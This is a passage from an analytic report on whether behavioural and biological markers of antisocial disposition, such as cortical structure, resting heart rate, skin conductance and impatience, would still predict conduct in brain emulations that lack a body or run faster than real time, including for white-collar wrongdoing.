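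Predictors of all kinds, including brain scans, normally lose some accuracy when applied to new people. FoVOx, a tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending from register data, had an AUC of 0.77 in the group used to build it and about 0.70 in a newer group. Guessing would score 0.5, so the tool lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance, even though both groups were living people from the same country.

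### Brain structure and psychopathy scores

Brain activity during a task depends on the person's mood, effort and understanding of the instructions. Brain structure is more stable, and it is closer to what technicians would capture when scanning the applicant's brain for emulation. The largest recent study of structure is *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026). It divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 360 parcels and measured their thickness and surface area in 804 prisoners. It compared these measurements with the men's scores on the two groups of PCL-R items, factor 1 (callousness and manipulation) and factor 2 (impulsivity and an antisocial way of life).

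Men with higher factor 1 scores had a larger surface area in 103 of the parcels, while men with higher factor 2 scores had a larger surface area in three. The researchers also trained a model on about 640 of the men and tested it on the remaining 160. In the test group, surface area explained about 8% of the variation in factor 1, with a plausible range of 2% to 13%, and thickness explained about 6%. Neither measure predicted factor 2.

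An explained variance of 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual scores. That is respectable for this field, but it is of little help in making a decision about one person. Factor 1 scores run from 0 to 16 and had a standard deviation of 3.6 points in this sample. Guessing the average score for everyone would therefore typically be wrong by about 3.6 points, and using the surface-area model would reduce that error to about 3.5 points.

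Comparing the extremes gives a similar result. The 178 men with total scores of 30 or more had a larger total surface area than the 289 men with scores of 20 or less, by 0.39 standard deviations after adjustment for age, IQ and the volume inside the skull. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random man from the high group has a larger adjusted area than a random man from the low group about 61% of the time. This comparison leaves out the men with scores between 20 and 30, who would be harder to tell apart.

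Radecki and colleagues had expected smaller surface areas, not larger ones, because an earlier meta-analysis of 519 people had found less grey matter in psychopathy, and the volume of the cortex closely tracks its surface area. The result held up when they changed how they excluded poor scans, so it is probably a real feature of this sample. It is less certain to be a feature of psychopathy in general, because the men held back for testing came from the same prisons and were scanned on the same machine as the rest.

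This finding is also a step removed from what the screeners want to know, because the model predicted a rating and not conduct. Suppose factor 1 scores correlated at 0.3 with some later kind of harm, and brain structure carried information about the harm only through those scores. The correlation between the structural prediction and the harm would then be about 0.28 × 0.3, or 0.08. Brain structure also failed to predict factor 2, which is generally the better predictor of reoffending, according to Allen's review of the literature.

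This might matter less for emulation than for parole, because a measure that detects callousness but not impulsivity is in principle what Althaus and Baumann were asking for. But Radecki and colleagues caution that their results may not apply outside prison or to women.

### The missing null results

Reviews of the older research give a much more confident impression than these figures do. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared the findings of structural brain studies of psychopathy with reviewers' accounts of them. Of the 791 effects in 38 original studies, 64% were null, compared with 9% of the 1,001 effects reported in 45 reviews of such studies. A null effect here means that the researchers found no significant difference or association.

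Jalava and colleagues call this coding bias. A single scanning study may test dozens of brain regions, and a reviewer who extracts only the regions that differed will make the literature look consistent without misreporting any result. The problem was no smaller in recent reviews than in older ones. Reviews that recommended uses in court or in treatment were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones, which is worrying for anyone who would use them to screen emulation candidates.

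However, a null result in a small study is weak evidence that no difference exists. If the true differences are as small as those Radecki and colleagues found, a study of thirty people would usually miss them. In the original studies, 36% of the effects were positive, many more than the 5% or so expected by chance, although selective publication will account for some of the excess. Most likely, real differences exist but are small and vary from sample to sample, and reviewers have made them look large and well established.

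### What a weak marker is worth to a screener

A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing whom to emulate. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would commit a serious offence in their biological lives, a test as good as the best model of Steele and colleagues would flag about 17 of them, along with 288 of the 980 harmless candidates. Only one in eighteen of the people flagged would be dangerous, far too few to justify keeping anyone in prison. But a laboratory with one place to fill could turn away all 305 and choose from the other 695, which would reduce the risk of selecting a dangerous candidate from 2% to about 0.5%.

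Screening with the cingulate measure alone, split at the median as in the 2013 study, would lower the risk among those who passed only to about 1.5%. If the measure performed as it did in Allen's new men, the risk might not drop at all. If the sign had reversed, as it did in the women, screening would raise the risk. A laboratory can tolerate a weak marker, because the only loss is some good candidates, but not one that predicts in the wrong direction without anyone noticing.

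Settling how strong the markers really are would take much larger studies. For an AUC near 0.65, a standard approximation gives the squared standard error as

SE² ≈ 0.09/n₁ + 0.06/n₀

where n₁ is the number of people who go on to offend and n₀ the number who do not. The first term usually dominates, because offenders are the smaller group. With the nine violent rearrests and 87 other men of the 2013 study, the margin of error would be about ±0.20, so a marker that looked moderately good could be anything from worthless to excellent. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 takes about 150 violent offenders. At the same rate of violence, researchers would have to scan and follow about 1,600 released prisoners. If they studied people more like the applicant, and 2% of them offended, they would need 7,500.

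Those numbers are for a marker on its own. To show that a scan improves on predictions from age, record and interview, as it seemed to in the women, researchers would have to detect a rise in AUC of about 0.02. That would probably take several thousand people, even in a prison population. They would also need to fix the brain region, the direction of the effect and the cut-off before seeing any outcomes, and a different laboratory should run the test on a different scanner.

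## Markers without a biological body and at another speed

Studies of that size would show how well a marker works in people with living bodies. Whether it would still work in an emulation depends on why it works in them.

### Proxy markers and causal markers

A measurement can be associated with conduct for two quite different reasons. In this diagram, each arrow means "causes":

- Causal marker: measured process → conduct
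- Proxy marker: measurement ← shared cause → conduct

Heart transplants show why it matters whether a slow heartbeat causes violence or only accompanies it. Surgeons cut the nerves between the patient's brain and heart, and the new heart then usually beats 90 to 110 times a minute at rest, whatever the patient is like. If slow hearts accompany violence only because some trait of the brain produces both, a pulse taken after the operation would not be evidence of the trait, because the trait can no longer affect the heart through those nerves. A pulse taken the year before would be as informative as ever, since the patient still has the trait. But if a slow heartbeat itself makes people violent, the old reading is out of date, and anyone assessing the patient should use the new one.

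Emulation would separate the mind from every organ below the neck, so a marker's validity depends on when it is measured. If operators measure the emulation itself, a proxy marker fails once nothing connects it to the cause it shares with antisocial disposition, while a causal marker works if the emulation reproduces the process it measures. The screeners, however, would measure the applicant before the scan. A proxy reading taken then stays useful if the emulation reproduces the shared cause, even if the emulation has no heart. A causal reading taken then is useless if it measured a bodily process that the emulation omits.

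If the shared cause explains the whole association, and the relations are linear, the correlation between marker and conduct is the product of two others:

r(marker, conduct) = r(marker, cause) × r(cause, conduct)

For example, if a trait correlates at −0.4 with heart rate and at 0.3 with later harm, heart rate correlates at −0.12 with harm. If every emulation then gets the same simulated heart, the simulated heart rate doesn't predict harm. A heart rate reading taken before the scan still correlates at −0.12 with harm, as long as the trait still correlates at 0.3 with harm after emulation.

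### What a slow heart indicates

Low heart rate has a small but real association with crime in very large samples. Karolinska Institutet (2015) describes a study of 710,264 Swedish men whose pulse the army measured at about age 18. Men with at most 60 beats a minute were 39% more likely to be convicted of a violent crime than those with at least 83, and 25% more likely to be convicted of a non-violent one. About 5.6% of all the men were convicted of a violent crime, so the gap between the slowest and fastest groups is roughly two percentage points. Among 407,533 conscripts who already had a conviction, low heart rate was associated with a 23% higher rate of violent reoffending, according to *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending*. Low blood pressure also predicted reoffending, which suggests that low heart rate may be one sign of a broader physiological trait.

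*Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour* describes the two main theories of why a low resting heart rate is linked to antisocial behaviour. According to the fearlessness theory, people with slow hearts are harder to frighten, partly because their bodies react less to unpleasant events, so they fail to connect bad behaviour with punishment and repeat it. According to the sensation-seeking theory, they are chronically under-aroused, which feels unpleasant, and they break rules to raise their arousal to a comfortable level.

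The theories have different consequences for an emulation. A high threshold for fear would probably lie mostly in the brain, so a faithful emulation would inherit it, and the applicant's pulse before the scan would still be evidence of her disposition. Under-arousal may instead depend on signals from the body. If so, an emulation without a body might be under-aroused whoever it came from, and the craving for excitement would no longer distinguish candidates. Operators who simulated a more aroused body might remove the craving altogether.

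A third interpretation is that a slow resting pulse reflects a coping response to mild stress, in which the vagus nerve, the main parasympathetic nerve to the heart, slows the beat. *Increased cardiac vagal tone in childhood-only, adolescent-only, and persistently antisocial teenagers* revisits this old suggestion. A boy sitting in a laboratory with a cuff on his arm is not entirely at rest, so if this is right, his "resting" heart rate is partly a measure of how he handles being tested.

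The British cohort study gives some support to the sensation-seeking explanation. Hammerton and colleagues found that teenagers reported 0.08 more types of antisocial activity (out of eight) at age 15 for every 10 fewer heartbeats per minute at age 12. Sensation seeking at age 14 accounted for 0.06 of this, but that fell to 0.01 once the researchers also adjusted for factors such as weight, exercise, early smoking and parents' crimes.

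### Testing whether the heartbeat is a cause

An ordinary follow-up study cannot tell a causal marker from a proxy, because nobody assigns people their heart rates. Genes come close to doing so. Chance decides which variants a child gets from each parent, and some variants slightly raise or lower the heart rate. If a slow heart made people antisocial, those who inherited the slowing variants should behave worse. This method is called Mendelian randomisation. Each variant gives one estimate:

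estimated effect of heart rate = variant's effect on antisocial behaviour ÷ variant's effect on heart rate

*Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour* combined estimates from 278 genetic variants, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The variants' effects on heart rate were estimated in 458,835 people and their effects on antisocial behaviour in another 85,359. The combined estimate was −0.0004 units of antisocial behaviour per beat per minute, with a plausible range of −0.004 to 0.004 (p = 0.841). If heart rate had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 84% of the time. The method could detect some effects, since it found the effect of heart rate on heart-rate variability that the researchers expected.

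The method is valid only if the variants affect behaviour solely through heart rate. It may also have missed a small effect, because the variants explained only about 5% of the differences in heart rate and the behavioural sample was small for a genetic study. The outcome combined teenage delinquency with violent crime, whereas in an earlier meta-analysis the association was strongest in the most violent offenders and in people with psychopathy. A slow heart rate could therefore still contribute to serious violence without this test detecting it.

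Comparisons of relatives also suggest that heart rate is a proxy rather than a cause. If a slow heart caused offending, the brother with the slower heart should offend more. If genes explain the association, the difference between relatives should shrink as they become more closely related. *The causal nature of the association between resting pulse in late adolescence* (2020) made such comparisons among 369,301 Swedish men. It and an earlier twin study both attributed the whole association to genetic effects. Yet the 278-variant study found no significant genetic correlation between heart rate and antisocial behaviour (0.057, p = 0.169). These results can be reconciled because common variants capture only part of what people inherit, but nobody has identified the shared cause.

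If a slow heart rate and antisocial behavior have a shared cause, it matters to screeners what that cause is. For example, athletic boys might have slower hearts and also spend more evenings out with friends, where fights happen. The shared cause would then be a way of life that the applicant's emulation will not have, so the applicant's heart rate would not help predict the emulation's behavior. If heart rate instead reflected a trait of the brain, it could remain a valid marker without the body.

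Beta-blockers offer another test. They slow the heart, so if a slow heart rate caused violence, people should be more violent while taking them. Molero, Kaddoura and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between β-blockers and psychiatric and behavioural outcomes*, followed 1.4 million Swedes who had collected prescriptions and compared each person's time on the drugs with their time off them, which removes the influence of anything stable about a person, including genes. The rate of violent crime charges was 13% lower during treatment, with a plausible range of 7% to 19%. Antihistamines and a different class of blood pressure drug showed no such reduction, so regular contact with doctors is an unlikely explanation.

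Beta-blockers slow the heart, and treatment with them is followed by less violence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a slow heart is itself dangerous. This does not show that slow hearts make people peaceful, because the drugs also block adrenaline and noradrenaline. Molero and colleagues suggest that they may reduce violence through mild sedation or by damping the "fight or flight" response, in the body or in the brain. People may also start or stop treatment when their lives are changing in other ways. Nearly 87% of the patients were at least 50, an age at which few people are violent, and violence did not fall significantly among the 1% who had received the drugs for psychiatric or behavioural reasons.

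Heart rate is therefore probably a proxy. If a laboratory gave the applicant's emulation a simulated heart and set it to 58 beats a minute, that rate would be the laboratory's choice and would provide no information about her. If her emulated brain controlled the heart through simulated nerves, the rate would partly reflect her brain. But it would also depend on the heart's pacemaker cells, her size and her fitness, which the engineers would have to copy from her living body or make up.

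An adjustable heart would still let operators test whether heart rate itself affects conduct. They could run three copies of one person in identical circumstances at 50, 70 and 90 beats a minute. Apart from any randomness in the model, differences in conduct would have to come from the heartbeat, an effect that neither genetic nor drug studies can isolate. But the experiment would not show whether people with slow hearts make more dangerous emulations, because that question is about differences between the people emulated, and all three copies come from the same person.

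### Computing the other markers

Skin conductance is a particularly clear case of a proxy, because sweat glands play no part in the decision to hit someone. The brain sends a signal down the sympathetic nerves, the glands respond, and the skin conducts better. The operators of an emulation could leave out the glands and read the signal directly. This might even be a less noisy measure, because people's glands differ for reasons unrelated to fear.

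For fear conditioning to work, the emulation would have to hear the warning tone, find what follows unpleasant, and learn to connect the two. If its synapses could not change, it would never learn to fear the tone, and would look fearless however timid the original person had been. Testers would then mistake a defect in the model for a defect of character.

Scanner signals such as the cingulate response depend on blood flow. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygenated blood over the next several seconds, and the scanner detects the change. An emulation would have the neural activity but no blood. Its operators could calculate the response to an error directly from that activity, or add a model of the vessels to put the result on the same scale as the prison studies. Ageing, caffeine and vascular disease all alter blood flow, so a prisoner's scan reflects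 his vessels as well as his neurons. If some of the scan's predictive value came from the vessels, for example because years of drug use had damaged them, a purely neural measure would predict rearrest less well, even though it would measure brain activity better.

Electrical responses would probably keep their meaning best. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined currents of many thousands of neurons lying side by side. If j lists the currents at each point in the cortex, and the matrix L describes how the brain, skull and scalp spread them, the voltages at the electrodes are

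v = L j

An emulation would supply j, and L follows from ordinary physics. But these voltages arise because current enters a neuron at one end and leaves at the other, and a single-point neuron has no ends. Such neurons still meet the minimum standard of emulation described earlier. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires neurons with several compartments and a virtual body. A model that met this definition could produce a realistic error signal after a wrong button press, provided it could see the letters and move a finger.

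Hormones are different because they act back on the brain. Under stress, the brain signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands, which release cortisol into the blood. The cortisol reaches the brain and changes which genes its neurons use. An emulation without glands would still need some value for the cortisol reaching each neuron, and leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero. Schons includes interacting chemical systems with feedback in his stricter definition but leaves hormones out of his guide, which suggests the field has done little work on them.

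If engineers gave every emulation the same healthy cortisol rhythm, emulations of the boys with low cortisol and callous traits in the study mentioned earlier would no longer have low cortisol. Whether they stayed callous would depend on whether low cortisol had been maintaining the trait or only accompanying it, which a saliva test cannot determine.

A gene variant is the easiest marker to record but also the easiest to deprive of its effects, since the applicant's DNA sequence could be stored with her emulation without influencing how any simulated neuron fires. Some variants will already have shaped how her brain grew, and a good scan would capture the result. Others act continuously. The gene for monoamine oxidase A, much studied in connection with violence, codes for an enzyme that breaks down chemical messengers such as serotonin. A variant of that gene would continue to make a difference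 only if the model included the enzyme and gave it the right activity for her. Otherwise, the programmers' assumptions would in effect replace her variant.

Markers based on brain structure need hardly any extra modelling, since technicians could measure her cortex from the tissue and correct for shrinkage during chemical fixation. But the measurement would stay the same unless the model included growth and ageing. Without them, a brain-age test run ten years later would still give her age at death.

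### Markers from childhood

In several well-known results, readings taken in childhood, at age 3 or 12, predicted later crime. They may have done so because the traits they measured influenced how the child developed. For example, a boy who does not learn from being told off gets into trouble at school, is separated from better-behaved children, and picks up habits from the others. By forty, those habits are part of his brain, and emulating it without a heart, or with a faster one, would not undo them.

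A childhood marker could thus predict an emulation's conduct long after the process it measured had ended. It would do so through the effects of that process, which screeners could assess directly by examining the adult. Some of those effects, such as a criminal record or violent friends, would lie outside the brain and so would not be in the scan.

The effect may fade over time even in living people. Hammerton and colleagues found no overall effect of heart rate at age 12 on the level of antisocial behaviour participants had settled into by early adulthood. The results for the Swedish conscripts, whose pulse was taken later and who had up to 35 years in which to offend, are more favourable to the marker, though much of that offending probably happened while they were young. Neither result gives much reason to assess a forty-year-old woman by the heart rate recorded when she was at school.

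### Whether losing the body changes conduct

This report has so far treated the body mainly as a source of readings. If the body also helps to restrain people, removing it could change the antisocial disposition itself.

The best evidence that a heartbeat can affect behaviour comes from mice. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a virus to make the animals' heart muscle sensitive to light, then fitted them with small vests that held a lamp over the chest. Flashes drove their hearts at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts. The mice did not avoid the side of a chamber where this happened, so the racing heart was not unpleasant in itself. But they did avoid the exposed arms of a raised maze and the middle of an open box.

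In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Pacing made no difference while pressing was safe. When each press carried a 10% risk of a mild shock, the paced mice pressed more slowly or stopped, whereas ordinary mice cut back only when the risk reached 30%. Silencing part of the insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body, weakened the pacing's effect on anxiety-like behaviour.

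A fast heart made mice more cautious in risky settings, and an emulation might lose this kind of restraint. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, within the normal range for a mouse, had no effect, and the method could not slow a heart below its natural rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about the low heart rates in the crime studies.

Some people lose much of their bodily feedback through illness or injury. In pure autonomic failure, which usually begins in middle age or later, the autonomic nerves outside the brain degenerate, so the heart no longer races and the palms no longer sweat with emotion. Antonio Damasio has theorized that gut feelings help steer us away from bad risks. If he is right, people with this condition should make poor decisions. Psychologists often test this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks and gradually learn that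 two of the decks lose money.

In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), patients with autonomic failure did as well on the card task as healthy people. They were also as good at recognising facial expressions and working out what others were thinking, and did worse only on one test of attributing emotions. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (2001), North and O'Carroll likewise found no difference in card choices or winnings between healthy people and people with complete spinal cord injuries at neck level.

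Psychopathy is associated with weak bodily responses, but a screener who relied on skin conductance would also find hardly any response in these patients with autonomic failure, whose social judgement was nearly normal. Disease had cut the link between brain and skin, so the reading no longer indicated anything about their disposition. The same would be true in an emulation without sweat glands.

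Losing bodily feedback seems to affect feelings more than decisions. In *Autonomic contributions to empathy* (Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley, 2008), 15 patients with autonomic failure scored lower on a questionnaire about emotional empathy than both younger and older comparison groups, and age, sex, mood and disability did not explain the difference. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) found that people with complete spinal injuries had trouble judging their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes, though they could recognise emotions in faces. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites reports of less anxiety and less intense emotion after complete spinal injuries at the neck. A scanning study, *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states*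 (2001), found altered cingulate activity in people with autonomic failure. This is a problem for using a cingulate marker on an emulation, because losing the body could change the reading without any change in character.

None of these studies recorded offending, and their samples were small. They also cover only partial losses. North and O'Carroll point out that a neck injury leaves the vagus nerve and the hormones in place. Autonomic failure leaves touch, pain and movement. An emulation with no body would lose everything at once. But most of the patients had spent decades with working bodies, and *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* suggests that habits formed in those years may have protected them. The applicant has had forty such years, so she may resemble them in this respect.

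A loss of feeling could weaken the markers even if it made nobody cruel. For example, a kind person's restraint might total 8 points, with 4 from bodily feeling and 4 from principle and habit, while a callous person's might total 5, with 1 from feeling and 4 from principle and habit. Without a body, both would have 4, so a marker that correctly separated them in life would now separate two people who are equally likely to do harm. If the kind person's restraint came mostly from principle, the gap would survive. The studies of patients cannot show which case is correct, because none compared callous with kind people before and after the loss.

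### Running faster than the world

Changing an emulation's speed need not change anything from the inside if its neurons, simulated body and surroundings all change speed together, because the ratios between processes stay the same. At five times normal speed, a heart that beats 70 times in a subjective minute beats 350 times in a minute of clock time, and an error signal that peaks after 300 subjective milliseconds peaks after 60 milliseconds of clock time. Operators only need to take their readings in subjective time.

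The trouble starts when part of the world keeps its old pace. Human employers, courts and deliveries would all seem slow to a fast emulation, and waiting would become harder. Psychologists often describe impatience with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D the delay, V what the reward is worth to the person now, and k a measure of impatience. Take k = 0.05 per day. A reward of $1,000 in 30 days is worth 1,000 / (1 + 1.5), or $400. At five times human speed the same wait feels like 150 days, and the reward is worth 1,000 / (1 + 7.5), or about $118. If somebody offered $300 immediately instead, the original would wait and the emulation would take the money.

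The emulation is no more impatient than the original, since k has not changed. But an observer who counted the delay as 30 days would calculate a k of 0.25 and might conclude that emulation had damaged the woman's self-control. Delayed punishments would lose force in the same way as delayed rewards.

Speed would also affect how well a measure of impatience separated people. Suppose a more patient man has a k of 0.01. At human speed, he values the $1,000 at $769 and the woman values it at $400, so she would take an immediate $500 instead and he would not. At five times that speed, his figure drops to $400, and both would take the $500. He is still more patient, and a smaller immediate offer would still distinguish them, but a test that predicted in life which of them would take the $500 would no longer do so.

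All this assumes that impatience depends on subjective time. It might not, because an emulation can read a calendar, and people's impatience may partly reflect what they expect to happen on particular dates. Operators could also pause the emulation until the reward arrived, so that it felt no delay.

How large these effects could be depends on the hardware. The fivefold limit in the 2026 memo discussed earlier comes from the timing of the calculations. A detailed model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of subjective time, and all its processors must finish one step before starting the next. At five times human speed, each step can last only 20 microseconds, of which the calculation takes about 11. At ten times, each step could last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation. At the hundredfold speed imagined for the applicant, her 30-day wait would feel like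 more than eight years. To an emulation as slow as the Fudan University simulation (1/120th of natural speed), 30 days would feel like six hours, and the impatient woman would seem very patient.

A fast emulation insulted by a human would have more subjective time to calm down before the next remark. A two-second pause would feel like ten seconds at five times human speed and over three minutes at a hundred times. Markers of hot-tempered aggression might then predict little about how the emulation treats humans, but still predict how it treats other emulations running at its own speed.

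A fast emulation could also be lonely. At five times human speed, it would experience five weeks between weekly calls from a friend. At a hundred times, it would experience about two years. Several weeks alone make male mice more aggressive, so reliably that laboratories isolate them for that purpose. Evidence from people is harder to interpret because prisons often put prisoners who are already violent in solitary confinement. Neither situation closely matches that of an emulation that can talk to other emulations all day but has to wait to hear from everyone it used to know.

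### Measuring the same individual twice

Part of this question could be settled without an emulation. Swedish registers contain conscripts' pulse rates at 18, their later prescriptions for beta-blockers and their convictions. Researchers could check whether a slow pulse at 18 still predicts violence while people are taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart. If it does, the early reading must reflect something other than the current heart rate, which might persist in a mind without a heart. A negative result would be less clear because beta-blockers have many other effects.

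In the decisive study, researchers would record heart rate, fear conditioning and aggression in a group of mice, scan and emulate each one, and test whether these measurements predicted which emulations attacked a stranger. They would run every emulation with a full simulated body, without a heart, and with no bodily feedback, then repeat the tests at several speeds while part of the surroundings stayed slow. If the emulations kept the same ranking for aggression without a heart, heart rate would be a proxy for something in the brain. If the ranking collapsed but returned when the researchers restored each animal's own heart rate, the heartbeat would be a cause of the differences in aggression.

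Researchers would need about 85 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse brain costs more than $1,000 per neuron, or over $70 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. Fruit flies would be more realistic. They fight, and individual flies differ in their behaviour. Schons estimates about $100 per neuron for small animals, so mapping 85 flies would cost around $1.4 billion, and researchers would still have to turn the maps into emulations that can learn.

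## New incentives and new kinds of wrongdoing

The mouse experiment would count attacks on a stranger, and most research on markers has counted the human equivalents, such as assaults, thefts and rearrests. An emulation without a body could not hit anyone or break into a house, but it could falsify accounts, read private messages, sabotage a rival's work or abuse a position of authority. A marker that predicts assault might not predict these, even if emulation preserved everything about the applicant's brain.

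### Wrongdoing without a body

Zohny, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *Biomarkers for the Rich and Dangerous*, define white-collar crime as illegal, harmful activity without direct, intentional violence or direct, intentional invasion of somebody's immediate physical surroundings. The definition concerns the act and not the person's social class, so a labourer can commit a white-collar crime and a banker can commit a blue-collar one. Zohny and colleagues do not discuss emulations, but under their definition nearly every crime a bodiless emulation could commit would be white-collar. However, an emulation that steered a drone could be violent, and some of the worst things an emulation could do might not be illegal yet.

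These crimes can be very harmful. Zohny and colleagues mention pharmacists who diluted cancer drugs to raise their profits, and the gas leak that killed some 8,000 people at Bhopal, where the plant's owners had knowingly cut corners on safety. Yet they found hardly any research on biological markers for such conduct. In one volume on bioprediction, every chapter directly about criminal behaviour dealt with aggression, violence or antisocial behaviour.

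The imbalance continues in newer work. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (Romero-Martínez, Sarrate-Costa and Moya-Albiol, 2026) reviewed brain-imaging studies of adults with a history of aggression or of violent or antisocial behaviour, and excluded studies that did not report such a history. The rule is sensible for a review of violence, but a fraudster who had never hurt anyone would not have qualified as a case.

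### The brains of white-collar offenders

The limited direct evidence suggests that some markers may be reversed in white-collar offenders. *Increased Executive Functioning, Attention, and Cortical Thickness in White-Collar Criminals* (Raine, Laufer and colleagues, 2012) compared 21 white-collar offenders with 21 other offenders of similar age, sex, ethnicity and general level of offending. The white-collar group did better on tests of executive function, which includes planning and holding back a response. Their cortex was thicker in four areas, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people weigh up choices. The white-collar offenders were also more aroused, and their skin conductance rose more in response to new stimuli.

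The skin result complicates screening because researchers have linked *low* skin conductance to psychopathy. A test for weak sweat responses would pass these white-collar offenders more often than it would the other offenders.

The study had only 21 people in each group, so a difference had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. A study of this size will either miss a modest difference or exaggerate it, and Raine and colleagues call their results initial. The study also compared white-collar offenders with other offenders. The white-collar offenders might have unusually thick cortex, or they might have ordinary brains that differ from the others only because the other offenders have various deficits. A thick cortex would be a warning sign in an applicant only in the first case.

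A later study, *Increased Frontal Lobe Volume as a Neural Correlate of Gray-Collar Offending* (Ling, Raine and colleagues, 2019), is more informative on this point because its participants came from the general community. It measured the frontal lobe volume of 129 men and assessed how much "gray-collar" crime they had committed, a category that includes embezzlement, credit card fraud and tax evasion. Men with larger frontal lobes had committed more. After adjustment for age, ethnicity, intelligence, whole-brain volume and conventional crime, frontal volume explained 4.6% of the variation in gray-collar offending, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21.

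The association was concentrated in two regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. In the first rearrest study, the riskier men were those whose cingulate responded weakly to mistakes, whereas here they were those with more cingulate tissue. The findings are compatible because a region's size and its response to an error are different measurements. Still, a screener who thought the cingulate restrains crime in general would have to reconsider. Other laboratories need to repeat both studies of the brain and white-collar crime, since Raine and Yang worked on each of them.

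Brain measures may also distinguish offenders who get caught from those who do not. *Born this way?* describes a study that found less grey matter in "unsuccessful" psychopaths, meaning those with arrest histories, but not in "successful" ones. If that finding holds up, rejecting candidates with little grey matter would mainly remove people who are bad at avoiding arrest.

### Self-control depends on the comparison

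The criminologists Gottfredson and Hirschi argued that low self-control lies behind all crime, including white-collar crime. If they are right, a marker of impulsivity should predict fraud as well as assault, and a shift to new kinds of wrongdoing should not matter much. A meta-analysis found broad support for the theory, but Zohny and colleagues point out that none of the studies in it covered corporate or other white-collar offending.

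Simpson and Piquero (2002), in *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime*, tested the theory on corporate managers and managers in training with a factorial survey, in which people respond to invented scenarios whose details vary. Behavioural signs of low self-control were unrelated to willingness to offend. Respondents were more willing if a supervisor had ordered the act or if it would bring money or an advantage over competitors. They were less willing if the firm had a working compliance programme or if they considered the act highly immoral.

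The survey measured intentions, and managers may act less honestly after a bad quarter than they say they would. But the effect of a supervisor's order is relevant to the applicant, because her emulation could not easily resign and would work for people who control its hardware. Screeners could not predict what orders it will receive by measuring her brain.

Schoepfer, Piquero and Langton (2013) write in *Low self-control versus the desire-for-control* that the few tests of the self-control theory on white-collar and corporate crime have had mixed results. Nee, Button and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 white-collar offenders, gave them a personality questionnaire, and concluded that sensation seeking, appetite for risk and impulsivity were prominent. The sample is too small to establish much, but the findings do not fit the picture of the fraudster as a careful planner.

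Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison group. Blickle and colleagues (2006) compared 76 white-collar criminals who had been managers in German companies with 150 managers still working in such companies. *Profiles of the Dark Triad in Economic vs. Ordinary Offenders* (Halty, Visedo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that narcissism, hedonism and low self-control all predicted membership of the criminal group. White-collar offenders may therefore have more self-control than robbers but less than honest managers.

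People who apply for emulation would presumably resemble managers more than prisoners, so the German comparison is more relevant to screeners. It gives some reason to keep impulsivity as a warning sign. However, all 76 criminals had been caught, and impulsive fraudsters are probably easier to catch. Any careful fraudsters in the German companies would have been counted among the 150 supposedly honest managers.

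### Callousness as a common cause

Callousness gives defenders of the markers a better argument than self-control does, because assault and fraud may both come easily to people who do not care about their victims. Zohny and colleagues divide clinical psychopathy into four features: callousness, manipulation, an erratic lifestyle and antisocial behaviour. What they call "corporate psychopaths" have only the first two. In one study they cite, people with such traits were more accepting of accounting fraud and insider trading. A marker of callousness might therefore remain valid in an emulation even if a marker of impulsivity did not.

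The existing brain evidence comes mostly from people with all four features. For example, Zohny and colleagues describe a study of prison inmates in which those with high psychopathy scores had weaker connections between the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in evaluating rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They say it is unclear whether such findings would extend to corporate psychopaths. The weak connection is supposed to explain why psychopaths overvalue immediate rewards, and a patient fraudster does not seem to do this. The cortical surface area that Radecki and colleagues measured is a more promising marker here because it was weakly associated with callousness but not associated with impulsivity.

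Studies of prisoners have produced mixed results on whether white-collar offenders are especially callous. Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker gave questionnaires to 213 inmates of an American federal prison for *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders* (2012). The white-collar offenders scored higher than the other prisoners on some measures of psychopathic traits. Of the 127 white-collar offenders, 88 had also committed other kinds of crime, so the two categories overlap a good deal.

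Halty and colleagues found the reverse in a larger sample of 350 economic and 332 ordinary offenders in Spanish prisons. The economic offenders scored lower on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. They averaged 17.3 on psychopathy, compared with 19.9 for the ordinary offenders, on a scale from 9 to 45. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. If the scores follow bell curves, a random ordinary offender would outscore a random economic offender about 62% of the time.

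The Spanish result may partly reflect the questionnaire. Its psychopathy items include one about never having been in trouble with the law and one about payback being quick and nasty, which describe a violent offender better than an embezzler. Halty and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may miss a more strategic form of psychopathy. That explanation works less well for Machiavellianism, which is supposed to be the strategic trait, unless the economic offenders were better at hiding it, which questionnaires alone cannot establish.

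### How a marker can reverse without any change in the brain

So far the evidence suggests that a marker may predict some kinds of wrongdoing, fail to predict others, and predict a few in the wrong direction. What happens to it in a new setting then depends on which temptations are common there. For any group of people,

rate of offending = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … 

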